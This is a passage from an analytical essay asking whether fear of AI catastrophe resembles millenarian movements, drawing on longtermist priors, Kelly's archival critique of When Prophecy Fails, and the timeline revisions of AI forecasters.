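Mogensen shows that the second method is correct. If there is even a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, the chance that we are among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000. MacAskill had used the first method in a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and corrected it the following year. He explained that he was interested in the narrower claim that this century is the most influential and that civilisation also has an enormous future. In the example, that claim has a starting probability of 0.8 × 1/10,000,000, or 1 in 12.5 million.

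| Calculation | Starting probability | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One divided by the expected number of centuries (mistaken) | 1 in 8 million | 890,000 |
| Average of one divided by the number of centuries | 1 in 500 | 55 |
| The same, counting only the long history | 1 in 12.5 million | 1.4 million |

Evidence that statisticians would call decisive is more than enough to make the claim worth taking seriously if its starting probability is 1 in 500, but hardly helps if it is 1 in 12.5 million. Almost all of the 1 in 500 comes from the short-history scenario, in which civilisation ends fairly soon, so someone who relies on that figure can't also use it to argue that trillions of future people depend on us.

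The low starting probability therefore counts most heavily against the most heroic view, in which people rescue an enormous future from a danger that only their generation faces. It doesn't count in the same way against the danger itself, because the number of people who would live if a disaster didn't happen can't show that the disaster is unlikely. A person who expects AI to kill everyone soon thinks that history will be short, and the example assumed a 20% chance of that. The philosopher Toby Ord objected, in a comment on the post, that MacAskill's reasoning would leave almost no chance of extinction in the next century.

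### Being early and growing fast

In the example so far, our century is a random draw, but we know some unusual things about it. If civilisation does last for millions of years, we live near the start, and people can affect later generations but not earlier ones. Humanity is also still small and confined to one planet, so a given amount of money is a larger share of total resources than it would be in a civilisation spread across the galaxy, and ideas can reach everyone quickly.

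MacAskill thinks rapid economic growth is the best argument that our time is unusually influential. If the world economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would then produce ten billion billion times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. That can't happen, so fast growth can last for only a brief part of a long history. New technologies also arrive faster during such a period, including any that could decide the future.

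If there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, this gives our century a chance of 1 in 1,000, thousands of times higher than the 1 in 12.5 million. In the 2019 post, MacAskill put his own estimate between 0.1% and 1%, though he said it felt "very made-up". He added that rapid change also makes long-term plans less reliable, which reduces how much good people can do with them.

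Ord would start from a much higher figure. An early extinction rules out a later one, so he thinks the starting probability should fall over time. He illustrates this with Laplace's law of succession, under which an event that hasn't happened in *n* periods has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which makes the chance of a decisive event this century about 1 in 2,000. But Ord prefers to measure time in human lives, and about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. That raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% with a variant of the rule.

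MacAskill answered that the result depends on when we start counting, which could be the origin of our species or the industrial revolution. He also pointed out that, under the rule, the first human would have had a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever. Ord replied that he wouldn't normally use the rule for traits like strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from coming later. That answers the second objection but not the first. The two philosophers' starting estimates differ by a factor of thousands, even though neither knew anything about AI that the other didn't.

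### Karnofsky's most important century

*All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* opens Holden Karnofsky's series of essays arguing that this may be the most important century. He thinks advanced AI could cause an explosion in productivity by 2100, and that spacecraft could start settling the galaxy soon afterwards. Whoever controlled that process might be able to determine the values of the new settlements for billions of years.

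Karnofsky says the strangeness of such claims was probably the main reason he doubted them for years. He imagines readers deciding that he has "delusions of grandeur". He answers that the alternatives are strange too. If expansion through the galaxy took 100,000 years to begin, the delay wouldn't fill a single pixel on a timeline of the galaxy's history, and we would still be among the first of a vast number of people. The other alternative is that humanity never spreads through the galaxy. Karnofsky gives that more than a 50% chance, but he thinks being nearly certain of it would require extreme confidence about the limits of technology or about what people will choose to do.

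This is a good reply to anyone who thinks our time can't be special. But it supports a special era much better than a special century, since someone born 50,000 years from now would still be near the start of the galaxy's settlement. *Most Important Century*, Karnofsky's summary of the series, relies on the speed of economic growth to narrow the era to a century. *The Wild and Wacky Claims of Karnofsky's Most Important Century*, a critical essay, criticizes his claims as vague and says they seem to shift. His move from the era to the century matters because few people would find a heroic role in living within 100,000 years of a turning point.

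### Do later generations have more influence?

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a starting probability, is that people in later centuries can be expected to do more good than we can because knowledge is still growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, thought slavery was natural, and had never heard of most threats to humanity's survival. MacAskill thinks such a person would have done more good by passing resources on to us than by trying to shape the distant future directly. Invested money also grows, and at 5% a year it becomes about 17,000 times larger in 200 years.

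Mogensen finds it surprising that influence should increase over time, because the past affects the future and not the other way round. MacAskill can say that influence increases only because he leaves out the good people do by investing, and Mogensen can't find a clear line between investing and spending directly. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting other altruists as investment. Yet he mentions shaping the values of 1600 as a way people might have had influence then, as if that were direct spending.

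Mogensen also thinks MacAskill makes the wrong comparison. Suppose that a sum of money in 1600 could do one unit of good if spent and one unit if invested, and that both figures have now risen to ten. Spending has become ten times as effective, but that gives us no reason to save, because investing still does no more good than spending.

This seems right, and applying the argument to AI raises a further problem. Later generations will know more than we do only if they exist, so we can't use a trend towards greater knowledge to judge whether a catastrophe is near.

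### How much the feeling of being special is worth

MacAskill argued in a 2019 post that if we lived at the most influential time, we would almost certainly see signs of it, but that people at other times see such signs too. He supposed that this had happened in only one of the last hundred centuries, which gives a likelihood ratio of 100. He called that conservative, since people could easily have felt they were at a turning point during the rise of Christianity or Islam, the Reformation, the industrial revolution or the world wars. If it happened in 20 of the last hundred centuries, the ratio falls to 5, and a starting probability of 1 in 500 rises only to about 1 in 100.

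The more often people have wrongly felt that they lived at the turning point, the less we learn from feeling it ourselves. The same applies to any sign that people in ordinary centuries would also have seen, such as alarming news or a widespread sense of decline. It doesn't apply to evidence that earlier generations lacked. Joachim got his date by multiplying 42 generations by 30 years. Researchers today can measure economic growth and test what AI systems do. They may still reach wrong conclusions, but Joachim's mistake isn't evidence that they have.

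Some times have mattered more than others, and some people have recognized this at the time. John Adams, later the second US president, said that the institutions Americans were creating "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", so it was vital to begin them well. He may have overestimated how long they would last, but decisions made then still shape American politics. Another example is the invention of nuclear weapons, after which, according to an argument by Ord that Mogensen cites, the risk of humanity destroying itself first exceeded the risk from natural disasters.

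In October 1962, Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the world close to nuclear war. People who thought those two weeks were unusually dangerous were right, and they had much better evidence than a feeling, because American spy planes had photographed the missile sites.

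## What happens to apocalyptic groups when their predictions fail?

People who think they live at a turning point sometimes predict exactly when it will come. If the day passes quietly, the prediction is clearly wrong, so it can be used to test the persistence claim (that purpose keeps people believing against the evidence). For decades psychologists relied on one such failure, in a Chicago suburb in December 1954, which supposedly left the believers more committed than before. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Thomas Kelly (2025) uses newly unsealed papers to argue that much of this story is false.

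### Waiting for the flood

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 they told her that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that they would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Charles lost his job that December for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively.

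The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes a night when Martin repeatedly sent her followers outside to meet flying saucers that never came. Early on the 21st she received a new message, which became known as the Christmas message, that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The believers had refused most interviews until then, but now they contacted the press themselves. They announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve and hope that the aliens would arrive a few days late.

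Festinger and his co-authors had expected something like this. They thought that a failed prophecy would strengthen people's belief and make them look for converts under five conditions, which Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When The Bombs Drop*, summarise:

- people hold the belief with deep conviction, and it affects what they do
- they have made commitments because of it that they can't undo
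- the prediction is specific enough for events to refute it
- it undeniably fails
- the believers support one another

Their explanation became the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Festinger published in full in 1957. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two of their thoughts conflict, and it gives them a reason to change one of those thoughts. Laughead had lost his job over a flood that didn't happen. He could admit that he had lost it for nothing, or he could believe that he and his friends had saved the continent. The second belief would be easier to hold if other people shared it, so Festinger expected disappointed believers to look for converts.

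This discomfort differs from the purpose motive, because a person can hate feeling foolish without wanting to be a hero. But the Christmas message would have satisfied both needs, because it told people whom the newspapers were mocking that they had been right to wait and that their goodness had rescued everyone else.

### Kelly's evidence from the archive

Festinger and his co-authors argue that the group became more eager for converts after the prediction failed, so their case depends on the group having been quiet beforehand. They describe two press releases and a few talks in August and September 1954, followed by secrecy. Kelly found much more publicity than that. By May, according to Martin, the aliens had told her to "spread the news, tell the story". Other messages told Lillian Laughead to send copies to flying saucer clubs and put her husband in charge of publicity. The book reports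 that apparently none of the fifty or more people who received his first letter published it, but it appeared in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, alongside an announcement of a forthcoming book of Martin's teachings. Martin also talked to local children about her beliefs, and parents' groups objected.

Some of Kelly's other evidence is more ambiguous. According to the researchers' notes from 19 December, Martin was passing callers on to "lieutenants" because she had too much to do. By then the aliens had already failed to arrive when expected, so Festinger could have argued that this burst of recruiting followed a disappointment too. That argument wouldn't work for the letters and the planned book, which didn't follow a disappointment.

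Kelly also compares how the book treats two visitors. In early December, Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book presents the first visit as part of a period with little recruiting and the second as an example of the group's technique for winning converts.

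The most serious problem is Riecken's behaviour. Martin called him Brother Henry and told him he was God's favourite son. He wrote in his notes that he could probably have taken over the movement if he had had a message for it. When the aliens failed to arrive, he pressed members to admit the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it, and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead gave a long speech about holding on. "I've cut every bridge," he said. "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken thanked him, went back inside looking ecstatic, and announced that his doubts had gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin's eyes shone and she started writing. She then revealed the Christmas message.

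In his speech, Laughead states the persistence claim about as clearly as any believer is likely to, because he gives what he would lose by doubting as a reason not to doubt. But Riecken, whom he thought spiritually important, had just begged him for reassurance. Riecken didn't tell him what to say, so the reasons may well have been his own, but we don't know whether he would have reached the same conclusion if nobody had asked him.

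The paid observers also encouraged the group. Liz Williams told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man who rescued her from a flood, and Martin took her sudden arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Williams later faked messages from aliens for another member. When a psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams and a fellow observer urged her to drop the inquiry. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group. Lyman reports in The Spectator that they called the believers "idiots" and "pigs" in their notes. He adds that Kelly has put the files online, so other historians can check his reading.

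Kelly argues that the belief then died quickly. An observer who visited on Christmas Day found nobody in charge and no sign of recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and within two years she told a newspaper that nobody could know when a cataclysm would come. She kept receiving messages and teaching students under the name Sister Thedra. Her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the flood prediction or the Christmas message. Apart from the Laugheads, her 1954 circle seems to have dissolved completely.

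Festinger also changed his description of the group. *When Prophecy Fails* lists 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, where the Laugheads lived, and describes only eight of them as heavily committed. It also describes a new follower who left the vigil for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back. A year later, Festinger wrote that Martin's group of 25 to 30 people had "believed completely" in her messages.

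### Does Kelly overstate his case?

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting seemed a bit narrow. He would have liked more about how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. All three went on to study alien messages in Latin America. In May 1955 the Laugheads waited for another saucer, which a different psychic had predicted.

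Kelly doesn't think Martin's continued belief in aliens shows that she kept believing her prophecy. Festinger and his co-authors treated the Millerites, a Christian movement that expected Jesus to return in 1844, as having been proved wrong when he didn't. They didn't mean that the Millerites should have given up Christianity. By that standard, Martin could abandon her prophecy and still believe in aliens.

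This is a good answer from the historical record, but the claim that belief persists is broader than the theory Festinger was testing. Martin was important because the aliens spoke to her, and she kept that role long after she stopped talking about the flood. A critic could say this is exactly what we should expect if people believe for a sense of purpose, since they can drop a failed prediction and keep whatever makes them special. The failed prediction was not evidence about whether aliens exist, but it was strong evidence that her messages were unreliable, and she kept relying on them.

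Kelly's claim that Martin "recanted" is also rather strong. Martin said that she had never expected a physical rescue, but she had sent people outside to board flying saucers, so she was revising her past more than admitting a mistake. Laughead told the same magazine "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which turns the failure into a success. Both remarks look like attempts to reduce dissonance. Martin's later silence could mean that she had stopped believing in the prophecy, or only that it embarrassed her. Kelly found no record of a formal retraction by either of the Laugheads. His evidence that the group didn't become a thriving movement is much stronger than his evidence about what its leaders privately thought.

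Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who study dissonance, defended the theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reply to a New Yorker article that raised similar doubts. They point out that Festinger never said belief would always intensify after a failure, or that the effect would last forever. They also cite a 1975 experiment on Christians who read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who believed the article later expressed stronger faith in his divinity.

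Their reply protects the theory but makes it less useful to critics of people worried about AI. These critics usually have in mind someone who keeps believing for years, and a few days of renewed enthusiasm at Christmas wouldn't show that this happens.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* finds it ironic that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues fit their own theory better than Martin's followers did. On his account, they made a bold prediction, watched it fail, and then campaigned successfully to spread their theory. However, we don't know whether they still believed it, and researchers can defend a result just to protect their careers.

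### Other groups whose dates passed

In 1962 the psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published a study of a Pentecostal group that had expected a nuclear attack. According to Balch and colleagues, 135 believers went into fallout shelters, and 103 stayed underground for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out. They said God had been testing their faith and using them to warn an apathetic world. They still thought war was coming soon, but they made no effort to win converts, although they had plenty of chances. Kelly cites the study as one in which the failed prediction didn't produce "enduring conviction and proselytization". On Balch's account, however, the conviction did endure, at least until the follow-up interviews.

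The group's explanation also gave its members a role, because they now saw their six weeks underground, for a war that never came, as a service to everyone who had ignored the danger. This resembles the Christmas message, but this time no psychologist was there to prompt it.

Balch and colleagues observed one failed prediction firsthand. Leland Jensen, a 67-year-old chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a small sect that had split from the main Baha'i faith. He had gone to prison for a sexual offence against a 15-year-old patient, and said an angel had visited his cell and told him he was a figure from biblical prophecy. He predicted that a nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980 and kill a third of humanity within an hour. Two decades of disasters would follow, then peace in the year 2000.

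The sect met all five of Festinger's conditions. About 150 people in four states planned to enter shelters, and many had run up large debts to build them or had moved to Missoula to be near Jensen. He had staked all his teachings on the date, arguing in print that a religion unable to name the day and hour lacked divine guidance. The researchers joined believers in three shelters with his permission.

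In the shelter they describe in most detail, the predicted time passed and people said almost nothing. Some left quietly. At about 8:30 a large group went to a restaurant and ate mostly in silence. Nobody mentioned the bombs until a quarter past midnight, when the shelter manager casually asked a few believers what they thought, and most of them had little to say.

Jensen soon chose a new date, 7 May, and the researchers went back to the shelters with his followers. But the failed prediction did not strengthen members' belief, and they recruited less than before. Balch and colleagues interviewed 41 followers over the next six months. Some took months to admit how badly the failure had shaken them, so a researcher who spoke to them only in the first week might have taken their calm as a sign that they still believed.

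Balch and colleagues think social circumstances influenced these reactions more than any psychological drive. Martin's followers spent the night in one house with their prophet, who could offer an explanation within hours. Jensen's followers were scattered across several shelters and four states, and at first nobody told them what to think. If they are right, whether people keep believing depends partly on who is with them when the prediction fails. That would also make Riecken's part in the events of 1954 more important, because he was there and the others were waiting to hear from him.

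A movement can survive a failed prediction without being strengthened by it. The Jehovah's Witnesses have survived several, including one for 1975. They still have millions of members and preach door to door. But Kelly cites two studies, by Joseph Zygmunt in 1970 and Richard Singelenberg in 1989, which found that failed predictions reduced the group's recruiting.

The Baptist preacher William Miller, who founded the Millerites, calculated from the Bible when Jesus would return. The last of the movement's dates was 22 October 1844, and when it passed, most of his followers gave up or went back to other churches. The prophecy survived because a small minority reinterpreted it in a way that nobody could check. They decided that the date had been correct but that the event had taken place in heaven, and they went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million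 members.

### Do most groups survive?

Two influential reviews concluded that a failed prediction rarely destroys a religious group. J. Gordon Melton wrote in 1985 that times of testing tend to make such groups stronger. Lorne Dawson was more cautious in 1999, warning against relying on Martin's group as evidence, partly because so many of its members were researchers, but he still agreed with Festinger that many groups survive.

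Kelly (2025) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that the most common outcome of a failed prediction is the end of the group. He thinks earlier research suffers from survivorship bias, because groups that lasted are easier to find and study than groups that disappeared.

Suppose 100 groups make predictions that fail, and 20 of the groups survive. Historians later find 18 of the survivors, which have buildings and archives, but only 12 of the 80 that dissolved. They would conclude that 60% of groups survive (18 of 30), when the true figure is 20%.

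Kelly also disputes the reviewers' examples. According to his summary in the archival article, Melton gives five cases of survival, but two of those groups fell apart immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Dawson lists a Canadian group as a survivor, although the group no longer existed according to his source. Both men also count Martin's group as a survivor.

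These corrections badly weaken the claim that groups usually survive failed prophecies, but they don't quite establish that the failures cause groups to break up. Kelly's archival article quotes a historian who found that local flying saucer groups of the 1950s formed and broke up quickly, some within a few months, because of quarrels over personalities and status. Martin's group might have broken up by the following summer even if she had never named a date. To measure how much a failed prophecy harms a group, a researcher would need to compare groups whose prophecies failed with similar groups that made none.

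Kelly also finds that groups do better after a failed prediction if they based it on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than on a leader's private revelations or psychic powers. Martin's followers had only her word for the flood, so its failure to come discredited their sole source. But a Millerite could decide that Miller had miscalculated and keep believing the Bible, as most of his neighbours did.

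Someone who keeps their faith after a failed prediction may still be reasoning well. When a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it must be wrong, and it makes sense to doubt the weakest first. If someone was 99% sure of the Bible and 60% sure of Miller's arithmetic before October 1844, the failure should mostly have reduced their confidence in the arithmetic. A group can therefore survive a failed date partly because its members have learned the right lesson. But if they blamed the arithmetic every time, however many dates had passed, they would be avoiding the evidence.

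### Testing dissonance in the laboratory

Psychologists have run thousands of experiments on cognitive dissonance, so the theory doesn't depend on Martin's group. In one common method, researchers have people write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. They simply tell some people to write it, but remind others that they are free to refuse. Unlike the first group, the second can't tell themselves that they had no choice, so they should feel more dissonance and reduce it by moving towards the opinion they have just defended. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter, explains that researchers soon came to treat choice as necessary for this kind of change.

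Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their study on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people in each condition and an effect several times larger than is typical in social psychology. They found no significant difference in attitude between people who had a free choice about writing an essay and people who had less choice, but both groups favoured the position they had defended more than people who had written a neutral essay did. Dissonance could explain the second result, but so could the simpler idea that people find some of their own arguments convincing.

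The Harmon-Joneses object that people in the "low choice" group still felt fairly free, so they may have felt dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) agree that their participants reported more freedom than those in most earlier studies. But they found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group felt even freer, and researchers still took those results as support for the theory. Another team reanalysed the new data and found that people who felt freer while writing an essay against their own view changed their minds more. That fits the theory, but it could also be that people with firm opinions feel less free to write such an essay and are harder to persuade.

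Sleegers and colleagues tested only one method, and they don't claim to have disproved cognitive dissonance. Other methods may work better. Their survey of the research is still discouraging, because most earlier experiments that used this method had fewer than 20 people in each condition. Even a perfect replication would have shown only how writing an essay affects someone's opinion shortly afterward, not why someone might hold on to a belief for years after losing a job over it.

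### Who keeps believing?

The LessWrong discussion of Kelly's article mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, which used Festinger's book as a source. Yudkowsky proposed that doubters leave first after a prediction fails, so those who remain are more extreme on average. This could happen even if the book's account is wrong.

In a hypothetical group of ten, three people are 95% sure of a prophecy and seven are 60% sure, for an average of 70.5%. After the date passes, everyone becomes 15 points less confident, and anyone who falls below 50% leaves. The three who remain are each 80% sure. The group's average has risen by almost ten points, although every person has become less certain. To learn whether failure strengthens anyone's belief, a researcher has to follow the same people before and after the date, including those who leave.

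The same arithmetic makes it hard to attribute persistence to a sense of purpose. In 1954 the people who had sacrificed most, the Laugheads and Martin herself, stayed closest to their old beliefs, while people who had sacrificed little drifted away, as the persistence claim predicts. But those who sacrificed most were probably also the most convinced already, and someone who starts out 95% sure needs more evidence to change their mind than someone who starts out 60% sure. None of these studies compared people who were equally confident at the start but had different amounts to lose, and none measured how much purpose people got from the belief.

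The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim about persistence than the one in Festinger's book. People sometimes explain away a failed date, as the Pentecostals did in their shelters and the first Adventists did after 1844, and the explanation often leaves them with an honourable role. But recruiting generally fell or stayed low afterwards, and many groups broke up. Someone who accuses a believer of clinging to a refuted prediction can't assume that people normally do this, and needs evidence about that person. The same applies to accusing AI forecasters who move a date they have missed.

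## How closely does concern about AI catastrophe resemble a millenarian movement?

Millenarian movements expect an imminent, total transformation of the world, usually with rescue for the faithful. A critic who likens people who expect an AI catastrophe to these movements might point to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has changed the year in which he expects AI to overtake human experts at least eight times since 2018. The critic might compare him with Leland Jensen, who predicted a new date for nuclear war soon after his first one passed.

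### The case for the resemblance

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in 2008 that popular books about robots and AI repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The faithful felt out of place in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it with a perfect one, where they would live in purified bodies. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to upload their minds into machines and live in a virtual paradise, brought about by evolution instead of God. The parallel is close, but Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to what they predicted, unlike people who worry about AI catastrophe.

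An anthropologist compared a transhumanist conference in Britain with discussions on LessWrong and found both hope and despair. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death.) Speakers at the conference hoped to abolish suffering and expected humanity's descendants to leave Earth, while people on LessWrong feared that machines would dominate us. The anthropologist saw anxiety behind both, since people who long for a new world are usually unhappy with this one.

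Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also group people who are hopeful about AI with people who fear it. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want humanity's successors to settle space, singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, offers the idea as an explanation of why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

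Torres calls the bundle a secular religion. They told Religion News Service that it promises immortality and a heaven "in the literal heavens", and they see echoes of the last judgement in visions of AI apocalypse. After giving up the evangelical faith of their childhood, Torres took up transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole". This is direct testimony for the selection claim, but Torres now identifies as an "ardent apostate" and may remember transhumanism's appeal differently from how it felt at the time.

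In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan compares worries about AI to those of some medieval theologians, who worried about what an all-powerful God was free to do. They distinguished how God had chosen to act from everything God could do. Researchers now similarly distinguish a superhuman AI that shares human aims from one that might do anything. Moynihan thinks Christianity taught people to expect history to have a final, perfect answer, and that some people now expect AI to supply it. He wants them to notice this habit, but he doesn't think it makes the danger imaginary.

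Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL is "highly polemical" and ignores the parts of AI's history that don't fit. Torres replied that the concept is new and that people are using it more often, which doesn't answer Lazar's complaint about history.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that people who disagree fiercely about AI can share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Brennan thinks Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven TESCREAL beliefs as if they held them all, when an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Brennan also sees nothing sinister in atheists looking for meaning in improving the world. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual, because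 someone who believes AI might kill everyone within 30 years will put it ahead of climate change whatever their philosophy.

Torres, one of the best-known advocates of the religious comparison, shares some of the concerns of the people they criticise. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to build AGI would end with our species eliminated, and Brennan notes that they support a moratorium on AI research.

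### Comparing the features

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, divides the typical millenarian story into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, an intervention that saves it, and utopia. Thelot finds all six in talk about AI and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as expressions of ancient anxieties. But one of Thelot's examples of the saving intervention is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers found a real asteroid on course for Earth, their warnings would also fit much of the pattern, so fitting the pattern doesn't show whether a danger is real.

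Thelot also completes the millenarian pattern by combining the beliefs of different people. The belief in a utopia comes mainly from those who want to build AI, and the belief in a threat to survival mainly from those who want to stop them. A fairer comparison would count only the features found among people who expect a catastrophe.

The closest match is the belief that the end is near, since many people who fear AI catastrophe expect superhuman AI within a few years. The promise of rescue fits much less well. In most millenarian stories the faithful survive and the wicked perish, but an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who had predicted it. Moynihan draws a similar distinction between apocalypse, which completes the moral order of the universe, and extinction, which leaves nobody to care about right and wrong. Some people who fear AI hope for a wonderful future if researchers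 solve the technical problems in time, but they don't think believing in the danger earns anyone a place in it.

People worried about AI catastrophe still have a kind of elect. Brennan interviewed some who hoped to join a small elite that would shape humanity's future. Joining it would give them an important role before the catastrophe but would not protect them from it.

It is harder to judge whether concern about AI catastrophe rests on revealed authority. Eliezer Yudkowsky has unusual influence among rationalists, and some readers probably accept his conclusions without checking them. But anyone can read his arguments and look for mistakes, whereas Dorothy Martin's followers had only her word for what the aliens had told her. Many people who take AI risk seriously reject Yudkowsky's conclusions. Brennan told Religion News Service about parties where half the guests think the other half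 are driving humanity extinct, because some of them work at Anthropic. That disagreement would presumably have been settled if the community treated Yudkowsky's word as revelation.

The last feature is resistance to disproof. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that these futures "can neither be proven or disproven", only judged more or less plausible. That is largely true of extinction until it happens. But people who expect extinction also predict what AI will do before then, and we can see how they respond when those predictions turn out wrong.

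### What forecasters did when they were wrong

Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. In 1996, as a teenager, he predicted that it would come in 2021, and in 2000 he was still writing that it was a good thing and that people should help make it happen. In a series of blog posts in 2008, he wrote that he had been wrong to assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and then do it. He now thought that building one on that assumption could have killed everyone.

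Yudkowsky's early date was wrong, but he had abandoned the reasoning behind his optimism long before 2021. Unlike Martin, who claimed she had never expected a flying saucer to pick her up, he accurately described his old view and called it a mistake. His reversal on the danger of AI is weaker evidence against the purpose motive, because he kept a central role and thought he was working on the most important problem in the world both when he wanted to hasten superhuman AI and when he later wanted to make it safe.

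The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, has published many more numbers. Its scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and becoming superhuman during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. The title suggested more confidence in the year than the group had. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but that his median, the date by which he gave a 50% chance, had already slipped to 2028. The group kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

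The table shows their median forecasts for when AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The 2025 and January 2026 figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 figures apply the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
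|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

For most of a year, they moved their dates later. Lifland cited corrections to their model, and Kokotajlo said events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. A forecaster who needed the present to be decisive would have had reason to resist these changes. They also moved the dates before 2027 arrived, whereas Jensen moved his only after the bombs had failed to fall.

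*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo also reported 75%, from another way of averaging the individual predictions, and 84%, for the median prediction. They thought these figures were a worse guide, so they chose the method that made their scenario look less accurate.

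The forecast dates moved earlier again in April 2026. AI systems were completing longer programming tasks than before, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The largest recent change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main reason was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

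METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed. The contribution of AI alone would then be

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7,

which means progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

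Someone who is that surprised should either change their mind substantially or suspect the evidence, and there were reasons to suspect it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. With 1.4, the same calculation gives only about 1.3. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

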